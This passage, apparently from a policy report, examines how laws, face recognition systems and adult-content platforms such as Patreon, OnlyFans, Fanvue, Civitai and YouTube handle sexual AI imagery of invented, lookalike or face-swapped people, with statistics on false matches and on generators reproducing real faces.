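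The ruling in *Anderegg* has a limited effect, because someone who generates an image at home has also produced it, and the ruling leaves the production charge in place. Receiving an image may also be a crime. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, rejected a challenge by a man charged with receiving 20 obscene cartoons of minors on a computer, according to Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to hear the case of a man who, they wrote, was convicted under section 1466A for a hand-drawn cartoon of no real person. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that *Anderegg* shows that the Court needs to clarify the law.

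Some states have extended their laws to synthetic minors anyway. In 2025, North Dakota expanded its definition of a minor to include computer-generated minors and applied its possession offense to images of them. A defendant there could make the same argument Anderegg did, although the Seventh Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in North Dakota.

### Who can complain, and how quickly a picture must come down

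Under the Take It Down Act, the identifiable individual in a picture, or someone authorized to act for them, can ask a platform to remove it by sending a signed request. The request must include enough information to locate the picture and a good-faith statement that the individual did not consent to its publication. Emily Hart isn't a real person, so she can't sign a request and nobody can be authorized to act for her. A subscriber who feels deceived by her pictures has to rely on the platform's own rules or on consumer law.

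Complaints about AI systems and reports of sexual images of children don't have to come from the person shown. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the EU's AI Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. The complaint may lead to action against the system, but it won't necessarily remove a picture the system has already made. Anyone can also report a sexual image of an apparent child, so investigators can act before they know who the child is or whether the child exists.

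Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Take It Down Act have had to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Crime and Policing Act sets the same limit after notification and also requires companies to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The table compares these deadlines with those from the previous section for a complaint received at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

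| Rule | Time allowed | Latest response |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Sunday, 6 p.m. |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | 48 hours | Sunday, 6 p.m. |
| North Carolina, request from a performer | 72 hours | Monday, 6 p.m. |
| Visa | 5 business days | The next Friday |
| Mastercard | 7 business days | The Tuesday after that |

The card networks give sites longer to resolve a complaint, but Visa requires sites to remove illegal content immediately. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, so the person shown may need to send a new request for a cropped or recolored version.

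Fast removal helps victims but leaves little time to check a claim. Suppose a woman who resembles Emily Hart asks a platform to remove Emily's pictures because she believes they show her. The platform can't easily tell whether she is right, and the Take It Down Act protects it from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith, so it will probably remove the pictures. The Act gives the person who posted them no formal way to object.

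The NO FAKES bill would add a counter-notification procedure. If an uploader sent a counter-notification, the service would have to restore the material within 14 days unless the complainant sued. Anyone who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in a counter-notification would owe at least $25,000. The procedure would help a creator who can show how he made an invented figure, but it would also put pressure on a real victim, who would have to find a lawyer and sue within two weeks to keep a replica offline.

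### An accidental lookalike and a blended face

Suppose a man types a description of a blonde woman into an image generator and publishes the explicit picture it produces. By coincidence, the figure looks just like Ingrid, a dentist he has never heard of, and her patients recognize her at once.

Ingrid may be identifiable under the EU ban, but the man's purpose was not to make sexual images of her, and the ban excludes accidental generation. The company behind the generator probably hasn't broken the ban either, since a chance resemblance to one dentist isn't a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. If Ingrid writes to the man and he keeps generating pictures of the same figure, his purpose becomes much harder to defend.

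Under the Take It Down Act, he could argue that Ingrid does not "appear" in a picture that wasn't based on her. She could reply that the Act covers forgeries, in which the real person's body never appears, and that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish this picture from a photograph of her. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that he knowingly published a forgery of someone he didn't know existed. But Ingrid doesn't need a conviction to get the picture removed, and a platform with 48 hours to act will probably accept her request.

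Suppose the man makes the figure by combining photographs of four women in equal parts, and nobody recognizes any of them in it. All four are source persons, but none is identifiable in the result. Measuring a face's resemblance to a person is a technical problem, and these laws set no numerical threshold for it.

| Rule | Picture that looks like Ingrid by accident | Blend in which nobody is recognizable |
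|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nonconsensual sexual images | Probably no breach unless he continues after learning of her | Not covered |
| Take It Down Act | Removal likely; conviction unlikely | Not covered |
| NO FAKES, in its 2025 wording | Arguably a replica of her | Not covered |
| New York's advertising law, if the figure appears in an advertisement | Disclosure required, since she is not a performer | Disclosure required |
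| EU ban on child sexual abuse material | Covered if the figure looks like a child | Covered if the figure looks like a child |

But if one woman contributes most of the blended face and her friends recognize her, the EU ban would require her consent, though not that of the other three. If viewers recognized two of the women, both would have to consent.

The unrecognizable women may have claims under other laws. The EU regulation leaves national image and privacy rights in place, and data protection law may restrict what the man does with their photographs. But the women would first have to find out that he used the photographs, which they couldn't tell from the finished picture. Sydney Sweeney is in a similar position. Sam reportedly used her photograph for Emily Hart, but under laws that protect identifiable people, she would have a claim only if viewers could recognize her in Emily. Jennifer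 Lawrence, whom Dickson thought Emily slightly resembled, would have a stronger claim than Sweeney if the resemblance were close enough, even if Sam had never used a picture of her.

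## Finding out whether a depicted face belongs to someone

A moderator can't tell from a picture of a blonde nurse whether she exists. Face recognition software can compare her face with the photographs it holds, and a close match suggests that the picture shows or copies a real person. If there is no match, she may be invented, or she may be one of the billions of people whose photographs the software doesn't hold.

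### Comparing two faces

The software finds the face in the picture, then rotates and crops it to a standard position. A neural network turns the cropped image into a face template of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones from photographs of different people.

To compare two templates *a* and *b*, the software usually calculates their cosine similarity,

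(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 for identical templates and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The score is not the probability that the pictures show the same person, so whoever runs the software must choose a threshold above which it declares a match. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues did this by scoring pairs of photographs of different people and finding the score that only one pair in 1,000 exceeded. For one program it was 0.23, which is much closer to 0 than to 1.

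A higher threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that the software wrongly rejects. A developer can make either rate look good by letting the other get worse. NIST therefore fixes one and measures the other. For example, the vendor ROC (2025) cites the false non-match rate NIST measured for matching travelers to their visa photographs, with the false match rate fixed at one in a million.

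### Searching for one face among many

A bank compares a selfie with one portrait, but a platform that wants to know whether Emily Hart is a real woman has to compare her face with every template in a gallery, a stored collection of known people's templates. Each comparison adds another chance of a false match. NIST tests this kind of search separately from one-to-one comparison. The main photo set in NIST (2018) covered 12.3 million people, and the reported error rates depend on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold.

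If *f* is the false match rate, *N* the number of people in the gallery, and the comparisons are independent, an invented face matches at least one stranger with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The average number of false matches is *Nf*, the gallery size times the false match rate, which here is one. The table gives the chance for other galleries. Its first column of rates uses the federal standard's limit for selfie matching.

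| People in the gallery | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 4 million | over 99.99% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1.2% |
| 8 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.97% |

A law might allow explicit pictures of invented people only if the figure resembles nobody. If a site enforced this rule with a gallery of a million people and a false match rate of one in a million, it would reject 63% of honestly invented faces. A creator who kept generating new faces would need 2.7 attempts on average to get one through. With 4 million people in the gallery it would take about 55 attempts, and with 12 million about 160,000. So the more people the rule protected, the harder it would be to obey. The site could raise the match threshold to reject fewer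 invented faces, but then it would miss more replicas of real people. A face that passed could also still resemble someone outside the gallery.

A match is also weak evidence that a depicted face is a replica. Suppose a site checks 1,000 generated pictures, of which 100 are replicas of people in its million-person gallery and 900 show invented people. If the software finds 95 of the replicas, it also matches about 570 of the invented faces to strangers, so roughly 85% of the matched pictures show invented people. Someone has to look at each match, and the legal question is whether viewers would identify a particular person, which can't be determined from a similarity score.

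### Why the comparisons are not independent

The formula is based on independent comparisons with the same odds of a false match, but ordinary-looking faces match more often than distinctive ones. Suppose that nine in ten invented faces are distinctive and match a random stranger once in ten million comparisons, while the rest look ordinary and match 91 times as often. The average false match rate is still one in a million, but the chance that an invented face matches somebody in a gallery of a million falls from 63% to 19%. The people falsely matched are mostly those who look ordinary.

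False matches also depend on who is in the gallery, because relatives resemble each other and false match rates vary by demographic group. NIST measured the demographic differences in 2019 for nearly 200 algorithms, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. If a program confuses young women from one region more often than it confuses other people, an invented young woman from that region will match more strangers than expected from the average rate.

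Borsukiewicz and colleagues' results show that the formula can greatly overestimate matches. They compared nine collections of generated faces with photographs of real people, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. For a set of 494,000 photographs, the formula predicts a match for every generated face, and nearly every face had one, including those from generators that had never used the set. The researchers call such matches "phantom leakage". For CelebA, which shows 10,177 people, the formula also predicts matches for over 99.99% of faces, but the average match rate across five recognition programs was only 9% to 38%, depending on the collection of generated faces. For one collection, one program matched 0.3% of the faces to someone in CelebA and another matched 97.4%.

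One likely reason is that the researchers set their thresholds on a different set of photographs, so the real false match rate on CelebA was probably not one in 1,000. The formula helps explain why large searches produce chance matches, but a platform would have to test its own software on its own gallery to learn how many to expect.

### Whether generators reproduce real people

Image generators learn from photographs of real people, so some resemblances aren't due to chance. In *This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021), Webster, Rabin and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), the type of generator behind a popular website of supposedly nonexistent people. They trained GANs on photographs of known people and generated about 17,000 faces. They used an identification program, trained on different photographs of 8,631 people, to name the closest person to each face. If the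 program named someone suspiciously often, they guessed that the person was in the GAN's training data.

For a GAN trained on 40,000 photographs of 111 people, researchers flagged 59 people as being in the training data, and 41 of them were. Random guesses would have been correct about 1% of the time. For a GAN trained on 880 people, they flagged 21 and were right about three, barely better than chance. More varied training data seemed to make individuals harder to identify, but less so when some people appeared much more often than others. In a test with 300 photographs of each of 80 people and only 20 of each of 2,000 others, 18 of the 32 people flagged were among the 80. Celebrities probably also appear much more often than other people in data from the web, which would make them easier to identify.

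Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, later replaced GANs in most image generators. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion with the captions of the 350,000 training images that had the most duplicates. They generated 500 pictures per caption, 175 million in all. Different noise normally gives different pictures, so they suspected that the model had memorized a training image if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They confirmed 109 near-copies, and 58% of the images they extracted were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 images from 1,000 captions.

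These figures come from a search for the worst cases, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would get a copied photograph. But they are weak evidence of how often the models copy a person's likeness, because the researchers did not count a new picture of Barack Obama as memorized, even if he was recognizable.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces this kind of copying, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025). But in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that newer systems still reproduced training images, including some systems whose developers had removed duplicates.

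More recent studies check whether generated faces copy real people. Many examine collections of generated faces that developers use to train recognition software without real people's photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of these collections, describes a disagreement about one called Vec2Face. Its makers reported that 0.4% of generated samples overlapped with real people and discarded those samples, while another study concluded that the method failed to create new identities.

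Phantom leakage could explain some of these disputes, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for natural resemblance. It is the probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen generated person is closer to their nearest real person than a randomly chosen real person is to their nearest lookalike. A score above 50 suggests copying. Three of the nine collections scored above 50 against photographs their generators had used: IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3).

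CemiFace's score was partly due to copying, because five of the 55 pictures of each supposedly synthetic person were copies of real photographs. Without them, the score was still about 89. CemiFace scored highest against the real faces its makers had used to steer the generator toward particular identities, and only 44.4 against the photographs they had trained it on. This matters for Emily Hart because Sam reportedly gave an AI tool a photograph of Sydney Sweeney. A creator's input to a generator may affect the result more than the generator's training data does.

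An image generator can also memorize a person's likeness and reproduce it when given their name. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four image models the names of 1,269 public figures and a similar made-up name for each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and generated four pictures per name. If a model has memorized someone, the four faces should look alike and differ from the faces it produces for other names; otherwise, they should vary more and look generic.

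With the best-performing model, the test distinguished real names from made-up ones with an AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.95 for the more famous half of the real names. The other three models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 overall. Results for the least famous tenth were close to chance, as the researchers expected, since the models had probably not memorized those people. The test needs no photographs of the person, but it does need a name, so it can't identify someone in a finished picture.

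### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube has built the largest public system for finding real people in synthetic videos, and it searches only for people who have signed up. To enroll, an adult channel owner or manager must agree to biometric processing, submit a government ID and record a selfie video. The ID and selfie make it harder to enroll somebody else's face, but this step has the same weaknesses as a bank's remote check. Verification can take five days. YouTube then makes a template from the selfie video and the creator's own uploads.

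YouTube's likeness detection software scans each new video once for the faces of enrolled people and puts possible matches in a queue. It doesn't scan older videos, according to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026). The creator reviews each match and can ask YouTube to remove the video for violating their privacy, file a copyright request if the video reuses their footage, or leave it up. YouTube employees review privacy requests and may see a screenshot of the creator's selfie for comparison. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that detection does not guarantee removal, since YouTube also protects parody and satire.

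In October 2025, YouTube opened the tool to members of its Partner Program, which shares advertising income with creators. It extended access to some politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, and to entertainers in April. In May, it began opening the tool to all creators aged 18 or over. Android Authority (2026) reported that almost any eligible user counts as a creator.

MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* reports that about 4 million Partner Program members could already use the tool before this expansion. If all of them enrolled and the false match rate were one in a million, each new face would match four strangers on average. YouTube's help page gives neither an error rate nor the number of people enrolled. At the same rate, if users uploaded 10 million new faces a day, each enrolled creator would get about ten false matches a day, however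 many others had enrolled. YouTube tries to show only altered or AI-generated videos, which should reduce this number, but real footage of a creator may also appear in the queue, according to the help page.

So far creators have asked YouTube to remove relatively few videos. An executive told Axios (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*) that most matches were "fairly benign" or even good for creators' business. But that was before YouTube opened the tool to all adults, and creators with large audiences may welcome publicity that a private person would hate.

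Since August 2026 a likeness claim can also block a video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object:

- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- Nobody altered the content or made it with AI.
- The claimed person doesn't appear in the video.

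These grounds don't include the figure being invented. If Ingrid, the dentist who happens to look like a generated woman, enrolled and claimed a harmless video of that woman, the uploader would have to argue that Ingrid doesn't appear in it. He could lose even if he did invent the figure, because the software and Ingrid's patients would all recognize her. An AI label wouldn't help, since YouTube doesn't treat disclosure as permission to use someone's likeness.

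YouTube doesn't certify that a person is invented, and the uploader learns very little if nobody claims the video. The figure might be a replica of someone who hasn't enrolled, the software might have missed a match, or an enrolled person might have seen the video and not minded.

### Why a picture can't prove that nobody exists

Suppose one man generates a face that happens to look exactly like a woman in a remote village who has never appeared online, and another man generates her face on purpose from a photograph. The two pictures could look the same, but only the second man intended to show a real person. Software that detects generated images can't tell them apart, since both are generated.

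A face search can show that a depicted face closely resembles a known person's, but not that it belongs to nobody, even if the gallery included everyone on Earth. At a false match rate of one in a million, an invented face would match about 8,000 of 8 billion people. Keeping the chance of any false match down to 1% would require a rate of about one in 800 billion. That is far beyond anything NIST measures and probably impossible, because real people can look almost identical.

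The better question for a creator is how he made the figure, and he can keep evidence of that.

| Record | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The creator described a type of person and named nobody | Instructions he gave in another program |
| Reference images | Which photographs he used | Photographs he left out, or a generated reference that was itself a replica |
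| Model and version, with any add-on files | Whether someone had trained the model further on one woman's pictures | People in the original training data, which developers often don't disclose |
| Generation log, including the random starting noise | The order of steps, and the means to repeat them | Edits he made afterwards |

Nasr and colleagues describe a generated picture as the product of a model, a prompt and random noise. If an investigator has records of all three and runs the same software, she may be able to reproduce the picture. Success would be strong evidence that the creator did not use a photograph of a particular person, at least if the model is a standard version. She could then repeat the prompt with different noise. If nearly every result showed the same face, the model might have memorized someone, and she would have reason to search for that person.

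The records are still weaker evidence than a passport, because the creator can delete a reference image from his own files or invent a harmless prompt, and a description like "a young blonde nurse" will fit many real women. A log held by the company that runs the generator is more convincing, because the creator can't easily edit it. In Emily's case, such a log might show the photograph of Sweeney. A creator who reuses one generated face in hundreds of pictures needs records going back to the first picture, because the later logs will show only a generated face as the reference.

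Keeping this evidence takes little effort if the creator starts at the beginning, but is often impossible afterwards. Signed data such as Content Credentials can carry some of it with the file.

### Bodies and voices

A face search doesn't help a person whose face someone has replaced. If a producer films Nina and puts an invented face on her, the search may find nobody or a stranger who looks like the invented face, but it won't find Nina. The software would have to match her body instead, and a body's appearance changes with weight, pose, clothing and camera angle. A tattoo, scar or birthmark can be more distinctive than a face, but editing software can remove it, and many people have no visible marks. Nina can search for herself only if she knows the video exists, and a site can confirm her claim more easily if the producer kept the original footage.

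YouTube's detection tool began with faces. In September 2026 the company added voice to make its matches more accurate, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. On 4 December YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The artist can leave a match up or ask YouTube to remove it.

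A voice gives the software less identifying information than a clear picture of a face. The same person sounds different when whispering, shouting or singing, and music or a poor microphone can hide the differences between people. Impersonators can also sound very much like a famous singer without using AI. As with faces, a match with an enrolled singer doesn't show that anyone copied her, and a voice with no match may still belong to someone.

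### The privacy cost of a useful gallery

People who don't publish videos are the least likely to enroll, but they can also be victims of fake sexual images. A gallery could protect them only if it included them, and the simplest way to include them would be to collect templates of people who never asked to be enrolled.

YouTube compromises by matching faces only against a gallery of people who have opted in. The scan still has to detect every face in a video, including children's, but YouTube says that it immediately discards data on faces that don't match and can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled. It stores an enrolled person's selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after they last signed in, or until they turn the feature off. Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes* cites media reports that Google's general privacy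 policy might allow it to train AI models on creators' biometric data. Google says that it doesn't use the enrollment data to train its generative models without consent. Users have to trust the company on this, and if their template leaks, they can't change their face as they would a password.

Mistakes in large searches can also harm people who have nothing to do with the picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, up to March 2026, after face recognition software misidentified someone. A moderator who mistakes Emily for a real nurse does less damage, but if he contacts the nurse or her employer about the explicit pictures, she may have to explain that they aren't of her.

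Correct matches can be harmful too. A site could search a gallery covering most of the population to check whether a figure looks like a real woman, but the search would also return her name. Anyone with access to the gallery could use a single frame to identify an adult performer who uses a stage name.

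## How platforms treat synthetic and partly synthetic people

A face search can't prove that the woman in a picture is invented, so a platform that hosts sexual content has to decide which realistic figures to accept without that proof. Platforms' rules differ widely. On its adult pages, Patreon accepts a realistic AI figure only if it shows a real person who consented. OnlyFans accepts AI figures only if they show its verified creators. Fanvue accepts invented people if a verified operator labels them as AI. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, accepts invented people but refuses real ones.

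### Patreon and Fansly

Patreon, where fans pay creators for membership, has different rules for AI-generated sexual content depending on its style. Adult pages may show illustrated or animated AI figures without proof of consent. They may show "hyperrealistic" figures only if these depict real people who have documented their explicit consent.

A reviewer looks first at how lifelike the figure is. Patreon lists typical signs of realism, such as skin pores, individual eyelashes, natural lighting and an anatomically human body. Exaggerated features, a flat look or visible brush strokes suggest an illustration. Some figures are hard to classify, such as a computer-rendered woman who may have natural lighting and a human body but skin as smooth as plastic.

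For a realistic figure, Patreon relies on a consent document as evidence. In *Payment Processors’ Adult/18+ Requirements*, it tells creators to keep these documents indefinitely and says it may ask for them if a payment company requests it. Patreon checks the creator's own ID directly, but a reviewer could approve a realistic figure without seeing proof that the person exists. The rule therefore refuses creators who admit that the person is invented, but it can let through a creator who forges a consent form.

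Fansly, a competitor of OnlyFans, barred photorealistic AI content in June 2025, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Fanvue as Synthetic Creator Marketplace*. Reviewers there only have to judge whether AI content looks photorealistic, but the ban also stops a creator from selling a realistic replica of herself, even though she consents to it.

### OnlyFans and iWantEmpire

OnlyFans lets creators share AI-generated or AI-altered content only if it clearly features the verified creator and carries a label, as Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned* explains. AI Creator Ops, a site that summarizes platform policies, found the same rule in OnlyFans' help pages in May 2026. The terms of service, which OnlyFans last updated that month, require a caption such as "#ai", according to ConductAtlas' *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026). A smaller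 platform, Hidden, has nearly the same rule, which it sets out in Hidden's *Can I post AI-generated content?*

The reviewer compares the figure with the person on the ID, which is much easier than searching a gallery of millions for a match.

Cases are harder when the synthetic person resembles a real one. A 45-year-old creator might publish a replica that looks 25, and a reviewer would have to decide whether it still clearly features her. A match also does not show that the creator controls the account, since an agency could pay a woman for her ID and the use of her face.

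iWantEmpire, an adult content platform, has a similar rule but asks for more evidence. Under iWantEmpire's *AI-Generated and Animated Content*, which the company updated in June 2025, a figure must resemble the account owner or a verified performer, and can't resemble anyone else. The uploader creates a profile for the figure, with a stage name that starts with "AI" or "Animated", and submits two attachments:

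- the terms of service of the software that made the figure;
- a screenshot of the finished figure inside that software.

If the figure copies a performer other than the account owner, the uploader must also tag the real performer in the content. Viewers and reviewers can then see whose likeness it is.

The terms of service help show whether the uploader may sell what the software makes. The screenshot is some evidence that he made the figure rather than copying it from another site. But neither attachment shows which photographs he used, so the platform depends on the resemblance test to catch a stolen face. The platform also bans "deepfake content" without defining the term on that page.

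### Fanvue

Fanvue checks the operator's ID and selfie, as it did with the man behind Emily Hart, but the figure shown need not be a real person. Under Fanvue's *Community Guidelines*, creators must clearly disclose AI-generated media, for example with a watermark or caption. The figure must not resemble a minor, even if the prompt gives an adult age. Anyone who publishes a replica of a real person needs that person's documented consent and verified identity.

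Two Fanvue help pages don't fully match its guidelines. *AI Generated Content* bars AI media of any real person except the account owner, which would rule out a replica of a consenting colleague. The other allows face-swapped content if the creator verifies the real performer behind it. *AI Generated Content* refers readers to the guidelines for the full policy, so the guidelines probably prevail, but a creator who reads only one page could easily get the policy wrong.

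At least three moderators assess AI media under what Fanvue calls the "Reasonable Person's Test". The guidelines do not specify how many must object before Fanvue removes a picture, which could greatly affect the results. Suppose each moderator independently spots 30% of stolen faces and wrongly suspects 10% of legitimate pictures. If one objection is enough, the three of them catch 66% of stolen faces and reject 27% of legitimate pictures. If two must object, they catch 22% and reject 3%. In practice, moderators looking at the same picture will tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller.

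The most likely serious error is that a platform mistakes a real woman for an invented one. Fanvue asks for her consent only if the uploader admits she is real or a moderator suspects it.

Disclosure is easier to enforce, because Fanvue can attach a label to the account itself. Fanvue's *How do I know if a creator is AI?* tells subscribers to look for an AI tag at the bottom of the creator's profile text. In December 2025, the company barred undisclosed AI imagery from profile pictures, banners and introductory videos on public profiles. According to its *API Access & Usage Policy Updates* (2026), Fanvue removes a creator from its Discover page after a first violation of the profile standards, and after later ones it hides the whole profile until the creator fixes it.

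### Face coverings

Fanvue bars real creators from wearing face coverings that prevent identification, including masks, niqabs and burqas. The company says it has to identify everyone in its content and wants to prevent impersonation. Its checks on real people depend on the body, because a moderator needs to see the face of the person in a video to confirm that it matches the ID.

The rule excludes a real Muslim woman who will only appear in a niqab, even if she is willing to show her face privately to a moderator, but a man can generate and sell a picture of a woman in a niqab as long as he doesn't mislead subscribers into thinking she is real.

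A generated face hides a real woman at least as well as a mask does, and a moderator may not notice that her face is hidden. If a producer films Nina and replaces her face, the moderator can't match her to her ID from the finished video. Fanvue requires verification of the performer behind a face swap, but this fills the gap only if the producer says that there is a performer.

### Civitai

Users of Civitai share AI models, some of which make an image generator depict a particular person. On 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images depicting real people. The ban covers private individuals as well as celebrities, even when the pictures are harmless. It also covers fan art of characters a celebrity has played, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones.

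The breadth makes some sense for a site that distributes models. A picture of a woman in a raincoat shows only that, but someone who downloads a model of her face can use it to make explicit pictures, and the company can't know what each user will do with the file.

A reviewer has to decide whether the file or image is based on a real person. If it is, it is not allowed, even with that person's consent. Civitai said that it was working on standards for verifying consent, which could let some likeness models return, but until then a woman cannot share a model of herself.

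A reviewer is also likely to miss people they have never seen. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that automated systems can't detect AI models of people who aren't famous. A model named after an actress is easy to find, but a model of someone's former girlfriend under an invented name may look like a model of a fictional character.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people. During the notice period, its users organized to save them, and by July 2025 more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI software, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

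### The same four cases on each platform

The table shows whether each platform's rules would let a creator publish four kinds of content made with AI, assuming that the content breaks no other rule: a realistic replica of herself, a realistic invented woman, a video in which a performer she hired has a generated face, and a cartoon of an invented adult.

| Case | Patreon (adult page) | OnlyFans | iWantEmpire | Fanvue | Civitai |
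|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own replica | Yes, with documented consent | Yes, with a label | Yes, with a profile for the replica | Yes, with disclosure | No |
| Realistic invented woman | No | No | No | Yes, with disclosure | Yes |
| Generated face on a hired performer's body | Unclear, even with the performer's consent | No | Probably not | Yes, if she verifies the performer | Probably not |
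| Cartoon of an invented adult | Yes | No, since it doesn't feature her | No, since it must resemble a verified person | Yes, with disclosure | Yes |

Platforms differ on every case. Fansly's ban on photorealistic AI content would cover the first two and probably the third, but not the cartoon.

The hired performer is the hardest case for most of these rules. Patreon requires the people in a realistic AI picture to be real, and the performer is, but the woman viewers see doesn't fully match any real person. OnlyFans would refuse the video because it doesn't clearly feature the account holder. Even if the performer uploaded it to her own account, a reviewer could object that she isn't recognizable. iWantEmpire's resemblance test has the same effect. Fanvue has the only rule written for this situation, and it requires evidence from the right person.

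Aurélie Petit, a film scholar writing in Animation Studies, argues that platforms shouldn't extend their rules for live-action porn to everything they call AI porn. Animators often can't provide age or consent data for a fictional character, and software can now produce drawings that look the same as theirs. She describes Slushe, a site for adult art, as a better example. It accepts AI art if users label it, keeps that art off the home page, and forbids any artwork that depicts a real person, however the artist made it.

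*A Standard of Good Practice for Adult Services* (2025), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse images, lets platforms decide whether to allow artificial media. An adult service must assess whether uploads contain such media, and either block it or have a policy for it. The standard also requires software to estimate ages in all uploaded content before publication, which would include content showing an invented woman. But its ID and consent requirements concern individuals appearing in the content, which raises the same question about invented people as the laws do.

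### Why a platform might refuse someone who doesn't exist

Patreon's consent requirement exists to protect the person shown, but it also blocks sexual pictures of invented women because they can't sign anything. Nobody can humiliate or coerce an invented woman. Patreon does accept a sexual picture of a real woman if the creator has her consent, even though she can suffer from its publication.

The best defence of requiring evidence even for pictures of people who don't exist is that a reviewer can't tell which pictures those are. An uploader who has stolen a woman's face or body can say that she is AI-generated, and in a sense that is true. The uploader usually knows where the picture came from and the reviewer doesn't, so it is reasonable to make the uploader produce the evidence.

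There is good evidence that people steal footage in this way. 404 Media's *'AI Instagram Influencers' Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women's Bodies* described an invented influencer, "Adrianna Avellino", who had 94,000 Instagram followers and a $5-a-month Fanvue page. One of her videos used footage that the Australian model Ella Cervetto had published two days earlier. Another influencer sold $20 Patreon subscriptions to pictures with a generated face on the body of a well-known porn performer. An online guide demonstrated the technique on a stranger with about 2,000 followers. Few viewers would have recognized either her body or the generated face.

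Later in 2024, 404 Media reviewed more than 1,000 accounts of AI-generated influencers for *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, which WIRED supported, and found that 100 had published at least some real videos with replaced faces. If all 1,000 had applied to sell realistic sexual content on Patreon, its rule would have refused 900 accounts that didn't use such videos in order to stop 100 that did. Under Fanvue's rule, about 50 of the 100 would get through if moderators noticed half of the stolen videos.

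These numbers overstate how many harmless accounts Patreon's rule would affect, because some of the other 900 used images that resembled celebrities or came from AI models trained on real photographs. The reporters also didn't take a random sample, so one in ten isn't a reliable estimate for AI influencers in general.

The defence has two weaknesses. First, a thief willing to lie about a picture may also be willing to forge a consent form, and Patreon might not look at the form for years. Second, the honest creator of an invented woman has no form to offer, so he faces the strictest treatment. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the uploader should give him some way to meet it. Patreon could accept records of how he made the figure, such as the generator's log, and a refusal would then mean that he had failed to provide evidence that was available to him.

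### Pressure from payment processors

Several platforms changed their rules in 2025 and named payment companies as the reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai had barred some kinds of sexual content and stopped users from earning money from the likenesses of real people. Civitai lost its card processor anyway, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. Civitai announced its ban on content depicting real people on 22 May. It told users it had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners, and it also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act.

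Tensor.Art, a similar site, then "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In its June changes, Fansly also banned image generators and chatbots that respond to users' prompts, and much content showing human-like animals. Fansly said payment processors had classified some of that content as simulated bestiality, 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reported.

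Platforms may still suspend illustrations. In September 2026 the Japanese subscription site pixivFANBOX suspended sexual and violent fictional works, some of them years old, and openly blamed concerns raised by payment processors, according to Amber V (2026), in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*. Artists who avoid realistic figures are therefore not subject to Patreon's consent rule, but payment processors' concerns may still lead to the suspension of their work.

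In August 2025, after reports that it had forced game sites to remove adult titles, Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites (*Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, 2025). The company said it allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, "including illegal adult content".

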